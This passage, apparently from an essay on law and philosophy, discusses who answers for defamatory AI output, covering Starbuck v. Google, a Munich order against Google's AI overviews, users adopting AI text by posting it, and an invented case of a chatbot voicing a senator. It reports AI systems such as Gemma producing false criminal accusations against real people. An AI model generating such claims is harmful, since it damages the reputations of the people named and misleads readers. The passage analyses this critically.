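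Starbuck's prompts may matter more to other parts of the case. If nobody but Starbuck saw a statement, Google did not publish it to a third party. American law also generally bars people from suing over statements they consented to. Google could win on these grounds without showing that the words belonged to Starbuck.

But Google would still have to address the output that other people saw. The complaint in *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Starbuck, 2025) alleges that users who ask about Starbuck receive a false "biography", and it describes two people who approached him about accusations they had got from Google's AI. Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google's chief executive that the company's Gemma model had generated a false statement that Starbuck had been accused of child rape, and a claim that she had publicly defended him.

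Google distinguished between models for developers, such as Gemma, and consumer products. Blackburn replied in a second letter that this was no excuse, since Google's main model, Gemini, did not invent criminal allegations when asked the same question about her. One question is weak evidence, but it suggests that Google had some ability to prevent such answers. The distinction still matters for blame, because someone who deliberately pushes a developer tool until it fails has less reason to trust the result than someone who types a name into a search engine.

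### Posting the text as one's own

A user who publishes a model's output takes on more responsibility for it. The philosopher Sarah Fisher argues that a user who prompts a model has too little control over the text to be its sole author, because the model determines many of the details. But she accepts that the text can become the user's speech if they adopt it, for example by pasting it into a social media post.

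Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that this concession may undermine Fisher's case for labelling AI content. If pasting a text is enough to adopt it, posting a deepfake should be too, and much of what she wants to label would be the user's own speech. He asks what counts as adopting someone's speech but leaves the question open.

Part of the difficulty disappears if we separate choosing words from vouching for them, as we already do with speechwriters. A user can post a paragraph, label it as AI-written, and still vouch for every sentence. The label shows where the words came from, and the rest of the post shows whether the user stands behind them. A user who writes "This puts it better than I could" adopts the text, while one who writes "Look what ChatGPT wrote about me" does not. If the user adds no comment, readers will usually take the post as the user's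 own, so the user has adopted it.

This holds even if the user barely read the text. Brown observes that people can endorse or reject what they say, before or after saying it, even when they don't do so. He doubts that AI systems can endorse anything. A careless poster could have read the text properly and can still withdraw it, so it is fair to hold them to it.

### Answering for words that nobody asserted

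The Munich order forbids Google to assert or spread the false claims about the publisher. Google had objected that the claims were not its assertions. The court held that they were Google's own statements, based on what the overview contained, who controlled the system and how readers would understand it. The court came closer to agreeing with Google when it weighed the company's freedom of opinion. It observed that the overview did not express any person's conviction, because an algorithm had produced it. It therefore treated the overview mainly as business activity and gave Google's interest in free expression less weight.

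Google can assert something without believing it, as liars do. The bigger obstacle is that nobody at Google knew what the overview would say. Google's overviews cover almost anything people search for, unlike the police department's speeding notices. Displaying them as answers under its own name arguably commits Google to each of them, but that looks more like a guarantee than an assertion, as does a blanket endorsement of a clone's answers.

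The court did not need to settle this. The law often holds one party liable for what another did, as when an employer has to pay for an accident its delivery driver caused. Someone can also assert a falsehood without being liable for it. If an OpenAI employee had sent Riehl the accusation against Walters, the employee would certainly have asserted it, but Walters would still have had trouble showing any damage.

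Schneier and Sanders argue for liability without relying on a theory of assertion. A company that hired people to write its summaries would be liable for their errors, so exempting AI would reward companies for replacing those writers. They estimate that Google's overviews produce 16,000 errors a second, based on an error rate of about 10%. This assumes that every search produces an overview, so the true figure is probably lower. They accept that liability could make some AI products unprofitable. Google told the Munich court that liability could make AI in search impossible, but offered no evidence.

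American companies may have another defence in Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects websites from liability for content that someone else provides. Quinn Emanuel consider it unsettled whether this covers text that a company's own system generates. Some legal scholars also argue that a company's choices about what its chatbot may write are protected expression. Brown points out that a chatbot will still produce plenty of text its developers disagree with. A company could therefore express its values through the rules it gives a chatbot without asserting each sentence the chatbot writes.

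### A false accusation in a senator's voice

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to answer as Senator Ruth Ambler, and it replies, "I saw Peter Lorne take cash from a property developer." The names are invented, but they stand for two real, living people. The reply falsely accuses Lorne of corruption and presents Ambler as his accuser.

If only the user reads the reply, the operator has a much better defence than Google had in Munich. The user chose the persona and knows that Ambler is not speaking, so no reasonable user would take "I saw" as her testimony. But a user who had asked the character about corruption in local politics might assume that the model drew its claim about Lorne from real news reports. American courts have occasionally held novelists liable when readers recognised a real person in a character and took the story as fact. Here the reply uses Lorne's name, so readers would not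 have to work out who was meant.

The exact request matters too. If the user wrote "Have her say that she saw Lorne take cash," the user invented the accusation. If the user asked only for Ambler's views on housing, the system produced the accusation, although the user chose the speaker.

If the exchange took place on X, Grok's account would post the reply publicly. LG München I, following Germany's constitutional court, interpreted statements partly by the context readers could see. A visible request for role-play would therefore help xAI and weaken the Hamburg court's argument that users take Grok's posts as fact. But a screenshot might omit the request. The German orders also cover spreading false claims, so Lorne could argue that xAI had spread this claim even if it had not asserted it.

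A company that offered a ready-made "Ask Senator Ambler" chatbot would have a weaker defence because, like Superhuman, which Angwin is suing, it would have chosen the name itself. A clear notice that Ambler was not involved would protect her from false attribution, but it would do little to protect Lorne if users still believed that the chatbot's answers were based on facts.

The user might also post the sentence as a real quotation from Ambler. Like the invented quotation from Harrow, this would be a lie about Ambler, and it would also spread the accusation against Lorne. Quinn Emanuel warns that anyone who republishes an AI falsehood may face a defamation claim, and that the record of prompts and outputs can show what the user knew. Here, the record would show that the user had asked for the impersonation.

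Ambler asserts nothing in any of these versions. In the private chat, nobody asserts that she saw a bribe, and at most the chatbot asserts that Lorne took one. Without a record of Ambler accusing Lorne, a reader has no reason to believe she did, and the reply is not evidence that he took the money. The user is responsible for the false quotation, and also for the accusation if they asked for it. If the system invented the accusation, the operator should have to correct it once Lorne complains, even if the user chose Ambler's voice.
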